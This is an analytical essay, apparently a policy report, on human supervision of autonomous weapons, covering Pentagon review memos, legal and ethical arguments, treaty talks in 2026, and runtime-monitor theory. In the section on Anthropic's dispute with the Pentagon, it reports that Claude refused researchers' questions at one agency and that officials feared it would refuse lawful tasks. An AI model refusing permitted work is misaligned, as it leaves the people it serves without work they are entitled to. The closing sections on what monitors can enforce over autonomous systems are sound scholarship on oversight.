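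Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pushing its reviewers to work faster. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

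There is a good case for speed here, since a base without a working defence is also in danger, and the targets are mostly drones. The limit on repeat safety reviews would be riskier if the Pentagon extended it to weapons that attack people. Engineers often find out through a new review whether retraining has created a new risk.

The same priorities shape Project Agincourt, a plan to create a military command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The command is still a proposal, but Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that its planners have near-term deadlines.

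### Lawyers, soldiers and certificates

The legal argument for this approach comes largely from Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military lawyers then at the US Naval War College. Their 2013 article *"Out of the Loop"* distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from weapons that are used unlawfully. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody can direct it at a military target in any setting. A crude tank-seeking drone might not meet that definition, because a commander could use it lawfully in an empty desert, but launching it over a city would be unlawful. On this view, existing law already restricts where and when commanders may use autonomous weapons, and does not require a person to approve each shot.

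Proportionality is harder for supporters to address. Software can estimate how many civilians a strike may kill, and armed forces already use it for that. But the value of destroying a target changes during a battle, so people would have to set the acceptable level of harm in advance and keep revising it, which they cannot do for a drone they can no longer reach. Supporters can point out that nobody sees the target area when a cruise missile arrives an hour after launch. However, the person who launched the missile picked the building, while a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have picked only a type of target.

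Many supporters of testing rely on a comparison between machines and human soldiers made by Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor. He cited a US Army survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Arkin argued that if a machine could do better, more people would die if armies refused to use it.

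The survey is strong evidence that soldiers set a low standard for machines to meet, but it doesn't show that machines meet that standard. It measures attitudes and abuse, while drones typically fail by mistaking one thing for another. A fair comparison would show soldiers and machines the same scenes and count the wrongful attacks by each.

Soldiers and drones with equal error rates could also pose different dangers. If each wrongly attacks one bus in 1,000, the soldiers' mistakes will tend to be scattered, but a thousand drones with the same parameters may all fail on the same kind of bus. If one city uses that kind, the drones could attack many buses there in a day. Arkin supported a moratorium until machines met the standard, so his argument is better read as a condition for using them than as permission.

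Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed an institutional version of that condition in a 2019 article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* She argued that "meaningful human control" had no agreed definition, and that people under stress with poor information make bad decisions about using force. Keeping a person in direct control of a weapon might therefore make an attack worse. She wanted people to certify, through rigorous testing, that a weapon performs well enough before anyone uses it.

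Cummings is right that a human veto has no value in itself if the human is usually wrong. But her proposal relies heavily on the certifier. A regulator separate from the airlines certifies their autopilots, while the Pentagon buys its weapons, tests them, sets the passing standard and then uses them. Airliners also rarely face an opponent who studies the certified system for cases the testers missed.

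### Rules for the people who launch the weapon

The directive details how a weapon gets approved but gives much less detail on when a commander may launch it. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) tries to fill that gap. He argues that the Pentagon pays too much attention to what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He would define appropriate judgment across the whole process, from design to investigation, and bases his framework on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

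Under this approach, everyone who plans or conducts an autonomous attack would be certified through specialist training, under an organisation with overall charge of such weapons. Authority to launch would work as it does for other destructive munitions. A commander would have exercised the required judgment if a trained staff had planned a lawful attack. Deveraux warns against reserving this authority for unnecessarily senior officers. A few general restrictions would limit the targets and situations in which the weapons could be used, and each unit would have to use a checklist to add restrictions for its own mission. Units would also have to report and investigate any unintended attack. The lessons would be shared through a database, much as the military already does with aviation accidents.

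These rules are useful, and the database may be the best of them, since nobody can improve a weapon if only one unit knows about its errors. The argument behind the rules is weaker. Deveraux maintains that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because people design them, assign their missions, and decide when and where to use them. By that reasoning, people are also in control of a landmine, which he treats as a precedent for letting machines deny terrain to an enemy. Someone chose where to bury the mine, but nobody can intervene when a farmer walks past. If control means only that people made earlier decisions, every weapon is under control, and the word no longer distinguishes a good design from a bad one.

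Under international criminal law, commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This leaves a gap in accountability for autonomous weapons, because a drone cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. Schmitt replies that people would still be liable for their own decisions in the worst cases, such as when someone programs a weapon to attack civilians or a commander launches one knowing it will do so.

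Command responsibility does not cover an accident with an approved weapon. Suppose a commander launches a certified drone in the conditions it was certified for, and it kills a family through an error within its tested failure rate. Probably nobody has committed a crime. The family may get an investigation and perhaps compensation, and an officer may lose a promotion. Defenders of the system point out that the same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions. But a malfunctioning missile has usually departed from its design, while a trained model can make this error when working as its engineers built it.

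*Hands on the Trigger*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in April 2026, proposes certifying AI systems much earlier. Under the proposal, Congress would require systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard document called a model card would record the assessments, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses.

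The argument for early certification is that designers largely determine how well anyone can oversee a system, and operators can't repair a bad design in battle. Cancelling a programme also becomes much harder once money has gone into a factory and the weapon has a place in war plans, so an official who sees a serious flaw at the fielding stage will be under pressure to accept it. But a certificate issued before the contract describes an early version. If engineers retrain the model ten times before the first mission, the certificate will be a poor guide to the version in use unless someone repeats the assessments and updates it. Early certification therefore has to be done in addition to the directive's retesting.

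### Can a supplier's terms act as a guarantee?

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the military could use Claude, its general-purpose language model. The Pentagon had used Claude in classified work. According to press reports that ARI cites, operators used it inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, during the war with Iran. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

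Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept all lawful uses. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* recounts the Pentagon's argument that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, officials also feared that Claude might refuse a lawful task when a commander needed it, though they did not claim that Anthropic had sabotaged it.

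On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws. Anthropic sued, and the two cases led to opposite rulings. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the action under the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems, was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

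On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority held that this law requires no hostile motive, only a reasonable judgment that the product poses a risk. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law requires malice as well. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, attributing the exclusion to the company's refusal of the contract terms rather than to its public advocacy of AI safety.

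On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that the company argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, but it appears not to have decided by early December. The Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other systems in September, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads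 off Anthropic by October*.

OpenAI, a competitor, says it has kept a similar limit while working for the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's 8 July statement that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". They also exclude mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions.

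This sounds close to what the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. The difference may lie in how the contracts define their terms and who interprets them, but we can't tell from a one-line summary. A model that ranks targets for a drone operator might or might not count as "directing" a weapon. If the contract takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon could also change what the promise covers by rewriting the directive.

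A supplier's terms state a property, and a company is answerable for enforcing them. But they provide weak evidence that the property holds, because a supplier may not see what the military does with its model on a classified network. Enforcement is even weaker, because the same June memorandum that ordered the update of the directive bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. A supplier that discovers a breach can complain or sue, but it can't switch the model off.

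The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's limits could have stopped an operation, which is why the Pentagon wanted to be rid of them. A company's terms can keep its own model out of a weapon, but they cannot keep the weapon under supervision, because the Pentagon can change suppliers and most targeting drones don't need a large language model.

### A policy its owner can waive

Opponents of the institutional approach object that a government can suspend rules it wrote for itself. Under the directive, senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not suspend the separate rules on testing, human judgment or ending engagements that run too long, but a defense secretary can change those rules by rewriting the directive.

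Defenders correctly reply that the law of war would bind every commander even without the directive, and that law protects civilians from indiscriminate attacks. But on Schmitt and Thurnher's own reading, it does not require that anyone be able to stop a weapon after launch. In the United States, that part of supervision depends largely on policy.

Their better reply is that every guarantee from a state has this weakness. A state can replace the chip that holds a fixed limit or withdraw from a treaty. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want obedient weapons, which are less likely to kill their own troops or start a fight nobody ordered. That interest is strongest where an error would hit friendly forces, and weaker where it would hit foreign civilians in a war the military fears losing.

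Leaving a treaty is also a public act, while officials can grant a waiver in private. Congress has narrowed this difference somewhat by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can then object, but Congress would have to pass a law to restore a rule.

ARI proposes putting the main requirements in a statute from the start, so that the Pentagon could not remove them on its own. Its proposal would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. But the rule would not cover time-critical defences, and operational commanders could waive it.

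## The case for prohibiting weapons that cannot be supervised

A treaty would set some rules that no single government could waive. Its supporters also argue that nobody can credibly guarantee human supervision of some weapons, not even a state that tests carefully and never waives a rule. They therefore want states to ban those weapons and set binding limits on the rest.

If a drone keeps learning at the front, its makers cannot supply the evidence a guarantee needs, because last week's trials tested different parameters. The makers of a drone that targets people cannot define the guarantee in terms a sensor can check, because the lawfulness of an attack may depend on whether the person is trying to surrender. Holding an officer responsible would not provide the missing evidence or definition.

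Diplomats call the resulting plan the two-tier approach. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes it as a plan for states to prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and to place limits and requirements on all the others. In this general form the prohibition adds nothing, since UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 already reaffirms that nobody may use such a weapon. The disagreement is over which weapons the prohibition covers.

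### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are aimed at people and those that are unpredictable, meaning that users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC's (2026) working paper for the UN talks in August asked states to keep a draft prohibition in those terms, along with a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the ICRC's view, these provisions only put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

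The paper also proposed two rules that the draft lacked, according to the ICRC (2026) summary. One would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The other would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature".

Under the law's definition of a military objective, a tank is military by nature, while a block of flats becomes a lawful target only through its use, for instance when a sniper fires from it. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape, which is good evidence that it is a lawful target. But the shape of a building doesn't show whether a sniper is still inside.

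People are even harder for a weapon to identify as lawful targets, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is protected from attack but has much the same outline and heat signature as one who is fighting. The ban depends on what a weapon is designed to target, so it would not protect everyone an autonomous weapon might kill. A weapon designed to target tanks could still kill their crews, but it at least has a target it can recognise.

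The ICRC would then limit the remaining weapons by place, duration and scale as well as by target. To see roughly why these limits matter, suppose that civilian vehicles resembling the target appear at a steady rate per square kilometre per hour. A munition that searches fifty square kilometres for six hours would have 150 times as many chances to attack the wrong vehicle as one that searches four square kilometres for half an hour. Engineers could enforce such limits with the boundary checks and timers that supporters of fixed limits propose, but a treaty would oblige every party to have them.

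### Human control as the dividing line

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, agree with the ICRC about weapons aimed at people. For other weapons, they focus on human control rather than the machine's predictability. In *Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, Human Rights Watch (2025) called for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons operating without "meaningful human control" and requires such control over the rest.

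The two approaches could lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. For example, a munition with a one-hour timer and no radio link might search an empty stretch of sea for warship radars. Its effects are fairly predictable, so it might pass the ICRC's test. It would be under meaningful human control if choosing the area, the target type and the hour is enough, but not if someone must be able to call it back.

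Governments disagree about what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council who has long supported a ban, describes the range of definitions. They run from a commander giving a kill order before deploying the weapon to a person taking part in selecting and killing each human target in real time. With definitions this broad, an army could accept the term without changing how it operates.

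### Wallach's argument that control appears impossible

Wallach now doubts that any definition would help. In *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* (2023), he concluded that "Meaningful human control of AWS [autonomous weapons systems] appears impossible." He wrote this shortly after speaking at a summit in The Hague, where manufacturers promised to test the weapons thoroughly and generals promised to deploy them only under responsible commanders. He called such arguments naive.

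Wallach's main reason is that testing never ends. Whenever engineers fix a software error or add a feature, they can change how the weapon behaves elsewhere, and they may need to run another round of expensive tests. Learning makes this worse, because it can alter how the system processes information as well as what information it holds. Wallach argued in 2017 that nobody can retest a system that is constantly learning. He called it "foolhardy" to deploy weapons that can alter their own programming, and acknowledged that this would rule out many learning systems.

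Wallach also relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that very complex systems will sometimes fail even when nobody does anything wrong. His examples include a Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, that landed safely in December 1999 and then veered off the runway amid poor coordination between its operators and its software. Its nose collapsed, and the damage came to $5.3 million. Engineers often respond to such accidents by automating more, which he thinks makes the machine's behavior harder for its operators to predict.

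His third reason concerns rare events with large consequences. He imagines a commander who launches an autonomous drone with an 87 per cent chance of success, unaware that it also has a 1 per cent chance of escalating the war. One such launch might look reasonable, but if an army makes 200 of them and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one unintended escalation is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 per cent. Supervising each decision well would not remove this cumulative risk, because no single commander would see it.

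These arguments don't show that control is impossible. Wallach invented his figures for illustration, and the Global Hawk accident shows that people can misunderstand a machine, not how often weapons do harm. He also accepts that nothing except a law of physics is absolutely predictable. If predictability comes in degrees, someone has to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be before it is banned. His case is strong against weapons that keep learning in service, but much weaker against a weapon with a frozen model that searches a small area for one kind of ship.

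Wallach's plan is more flexible than his conclusion suggests. He would start from the principle that machines must not make life-and-death decisions. A human would have to authorise in real time any attack on people or on targets that might shelter them, and the power to veto an attack would not be enough. States could then seek exceptions, such as for missile defence or perhaps for attacks on uncrewed submarines.

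The plan's best feature is that a state seeking an exception would have to show that its weapon is controllable. At present, critics usually have to argue that a weapon is indiscriminate without seeing the test data.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

Amitai and Oren Etzioni, who proposed the AI Guardians, favour a much narrower ban. They think states have gone too far with autonomy to abandon it, and would begin by banning only fully autonomous weapons whose missions nobody can abort and which nobody can recall after launch. If such a weapon malfunctioned and attacked a city, nobody could stop it. It could also go on killing after the war had ended, as a forgotten landmine can.

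The Etzionis suggest that no rational policymaker would favour weapons that cannot be supervised, although they recognise that a threat to retaliate is more believable if the leader who makes it cannot call the weapons off. They argue that states might give up this advantage to be sure a ceasefire would hold.

One advantage of the proposal is that the test is simple, since a tester can send the abort order and see whether the weapon stops. But the result depends on whether the radio link is working. A ban on every autonomous drone that keeps attacking after losing its link would include the drones that armies facing jamming most want. The ban would cover very little if it allowed any drone that its operator could have recalled before the jamming began.

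A built-in timer would disable weapons still flying after a ceasefire, but it wouldn't prevent a malfunction in the first ten minutes. Even a working recall system doesn't help if a drone strikes the wrong target two seconds after finding it, before anyone has noticed the mistake.

### The elements that states adopted in September 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

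From 2024 to 2026, a CCW group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted the elements by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026, but the text is not binding.

The case for prohibition begins by defining the weapons. In den Bosch explained, according to a UN transcript from the last day, that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon is autonomous if people give it a category of target and it determines which objects to attack, but not if the people planning the attack have chosen a particular formation themselves. The US directive makes much the same distinction between targeting any tank of one model and targeting six tanks on a bridge.

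A week later, In den Bosch gave the fullest account of human judgment at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Read strictly, "human" in the new wording describes only the judgment. This may only be a drafting compromise, but a government could use it to argue that software may do the controlling.

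Before the text was adopted without a vote, Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. On that reading, a Harpy that attacks any radar it finds in its assigned zone would probably be acceptable.

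The elements require that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood" in different circumstances. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, In den Bosch explained two days before the text was final that the draft required only that understanding be possible, because it is difficult to ensure that someone does understand. A weapon might therefore meet the requirement when an engineer at the factory can understand its effects, even if the lieutenant who launches it does not.

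Earlier drafts had been more specific. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had asked states to keep. It attributes the weaker text to states including Russia and the United States.

The elements seem weakest on changes after deployment. In den Bosch described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, but mentioned no separate rule for weapons that learn in service or that engineers retrain. In the 3 September draft he had replaced "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous, presumably to mark which changes count. Neither word makes clear whether new parameters that alter one classification in 1,000 would require a new review. The final text also omits the references to design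 and development, although engineers decide then whether a model can learn after launch.

In den Bosch also cut a paragraph on manufacturing. The 2025 draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except minimal numbers for training and countermeasures. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

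### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, as Human Rights Watch (2026) announced shortly before the CCW's Review Conference. The conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

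Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. According to Khaama Press, citing Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled before the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

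The compromise gives the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained to AP that states had agreed merely to talk for a fourteenth year.

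Nakamitsu is right that the mandate is a step forward, since the group's previous task was only to formulate elements. But decisions still require consensus, so the governments that opposed a binding protocol in 2026 could block one in 2028.

States could avoid the veto by negotiating in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in an Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Support for a ban is lower than that vote suggests, since an "instrument" need not be binding. A treaty made in the Assembly would bind only the states that joined it, and the main producers of autonomous weapons could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

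### The case against a ban, and the replies

Russia argued at the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. The United States also prefers national guidelines, and sought flexibility on human judgment in the September text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

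The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a new rule prohibiting weapons that cannot be supervised might either repeat existing law or forbid attacks that are now lawful.

Austria replied at the same meeting that without common rules states will develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Existing law, as Schmitt and Thurnher read it, leaves a gap in supervision because it doesn't require anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch. If each state chooses its own method of control, others have to trust its priorities. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, while Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

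Opponents also argue that a ban would sacrifice real benefits. Russia maintains that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes the belief that these weapons would let forces operate where communications fail. Even resolution 80/57 recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Arkin's argument implies that a permanent ban on weapons aimed at people would lead to more deaths if machines came to outperform soldiers. Wallach's system of exceptions is a reasonable answer, because it would let a state present evidence that a machine outperforms soldiers before deploying it.

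Another objection is that any definition of the prohibited weapons will include useful defensive ones. Wallach concedes much of this. He describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. In his example, a walking robot carries explosives to a military outpost that becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. A strict rule would require someone to inspect the site before the explosion, but that rule would seem to apply to cruise missiles too.

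This objection is strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but the two-tier approach largely avoids it. Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon under a definition based on capability, yet the ICRC's proposal would regulate it rather than ban it, because its targets are missiles. A sentry gun on a border is the difficult case. Its owner would call it defensive, but its targets are people, so the ICRC's ban would cover it.

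The last objection is that a ban binds only those who comply. Wallach expects states to violate a ban on autonomous weapons more often than they violate the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and admits that the major powers could easily hide what their weapons can do. He answers that Iraqi and Syrian violations of those bans did not lead other states to adopt the weapons. A ban would also justify condemnation and sanctions, and might slow an arms race.

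A ban on weapons that cannot be supervised would be harder to maintain than the ban on chemical weapons. Most armies can fight well without poison gas, but a drone that keeps working through jamming may decide a battle, so an army whose enemy cheats would find it much harder to keep to the ban. This is a reason to keep the ban narrow. Armies that gave up autonomous attacks on people could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and artillery, and they could still retrain their models between missions if they agreed to freeze them during missions.

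Wallach's better reply is that national guidelines, like a ban, bind only the governments that choose to follow them. The leading military powers say they will keep control of their own autonomous weapons, but they cannot ensure that other states or armed groups will do the same.

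## Can human supervision be written as a testable requirement?

When a government says it will keep control of its weapons, others can hold it to that only if they can tell when it has failed. Similarly, engineers can't build a weapon to satisfy a phrase like "meaningful human control" until someone says what would violate it.

A requirement is testable if an inspector can describe, before the test, a result that would fail the weapon. "The munition shall not attack more than twenty minutes after arming" is testable because an attack in the twenty-first minute would violate it. "Commanders shall exercise appropriate judgment" is not testable, and neither is the rule in the CCW elements that a weapon's effects "can be understood", which doesn't specify who must understand them.

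### What control is supposed to mean

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the fullest philosophical account. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action only if they would have acted differently given a strong enough reason, and they adapt this theory to machines as two conditions.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to spare children, and children walk into the target area, the attack should stop. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

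The tracking condition suggests a kind of test. The philosophers describe a model that correctly told wolves from huskies in photographs, but did so by looking for snow in the background. More photographs of the same kind would never have exposed this, but a photograph of a husky in the snow would. A tester can check a targeting model in the same way, by changing one fact at a time. The output should change if the fact ought to matter and stay the same if it ought not to.

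Most of what an inspector needs is still missing, though. Someone has to decide whose reasons count, since the account allows them to be a legislator's or a designer's rather than the operator's, and how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that reliability may need a threshold. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to clear up an ambiguity in the idea so that designers can use it more easily.

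The tracing condition is harder to test because it concerns what people believe about themselves. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. On this account nobody satisfies the condition, so the weapon is outside human control even if every form is signed. An examiner can find out whether a commander knows the weapon's limits, but it is much harder to find out whether the commander feels answerable for what it does.

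A joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), is closer to something an engineer could use. It proposes that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgment and intent in each specific attack. It then lists three kinds of measures that help meet these requirements. Some restrict the weapon, through its target type, area, duration, explosive effect and fail-safe mechanisms. Others restrict the environment, for instance with an exclusion zone at sea or fences and warnings on land. The rest let the user watch the weapon and intervene.

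Restrictions on the weapon are easy to express as numbers. Restrictions on its environment are harder, because an inspector can confirm that a fence exists, but a finding that nobody is behind it starts to go out of date when the patrol leaves. Intervention is the hardest to test, because a log would record an approval whether the operator assessed the target or merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposal. The study warns that in the second case the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading as" a remote-controlled one.

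Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination of measures that would suit every situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, agree, and propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
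2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks without further human involvement.

The default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on any exception. Level 3 might be enough if planners had already identified the targets, or if a person had confirmed that no civilians were present. Level 4 might be enough for systems like Phalanx that defend occupied sites or vehicles. Level 5 would never be acceptable. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for more human control.

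Under these rules, an inspector could reject a weapon such as the radar-hunting Harpy because it operates at level 5, without debating the word "meaningful". But the levels only allocate authority, so Amoroso and Tamburrini add separate requirements for training and for software that can explain its recommendations.

Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, takes a more permissive approach in *Taming Killer Robots*. Cook would assess how long a weapon might go between leaving direct human control and striking, how large and populated its operating area is, and how well it distinguishes targets from everything else before attacking. A weapon that does poorly on one factor must do well on another. A landmine does badly because it can wait for decades and cannot tell a soldier from an animal. An air-to-air missile that chases one designated aircraft for a few minutes does well. A planned American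 vessel that could hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact falls between them, and Cook suggests improving its score by making it check in regularly.

Cook rejects a stricter proposal, under which commanders would need full awareness of the target area, because armies have fought without it since at least the invention of the catapult. The objection is fair, since that standard would outlaw most artillery. But his own test contains no numbers and doesn't say how much each factor counts, so two honest lawyers could assess the same weapon and disagree. He admits that states would probably exploit the grey area. Still, time and distance can be measured, and a treaty could specify figures for them.

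### What a monitor can enforce

Some requirements that an inspector can test before a mission cannot be enforced during one. Schneider's 2000 computer security paper, *Enforceable Security Policies*, examines monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only rules of the form "this never happens".

The proof rests on what the monitor knows. It sees the steps taken so far in one run of the program. It cannot compare that run with others that might have taken place, and it cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put things right. It also has to catch every violation after a finite number of steps. Let $P$ be the set of runs that obey the rule. If a run $\sigma$ breaks the rule, there must be some step $i$ by which the damage is beyond repair:

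$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation.

"Never attack outside the box" has this form, because nothing the drone does later can undo an attack outside the box. "The drone must eventually report to its operator" does not have this form, because however long the drone has been silent, it might still report in the next minute. There is therefore never a point when the monitor should halt it.

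Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. If the drone must report within ten minutes, there is a definite moment of failure, but halting the drone doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. Schneider noticed this exception, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, made it precise by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In one of the paper's examples, nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins. In another, a delivery must follow each request within three units of time. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it can neither make the delivery nor stop time from passing.

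Wherever possible, drafters should write a rule for weapons as a ban on attacking and make the human action a condition for lifting the ban. A monitor can enforce "the munition shall not attack until ten seconds after the operator's screen has shown the target" by holding fire, but it has no way to enforce "the operator shall review each target within ten seconds". Basin and colleagues mention more powerful monitors that can also insert actions. A drone's monitor that replaces a forbidden action with a turn for home is one of these, but it still can't make anyone pay attention.

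"The operator understands the situation" fails as a testable requirement because understanding is not a step in the program, and because the monitor receives the same button press whether the operator has studied the image or is acting out of habit.

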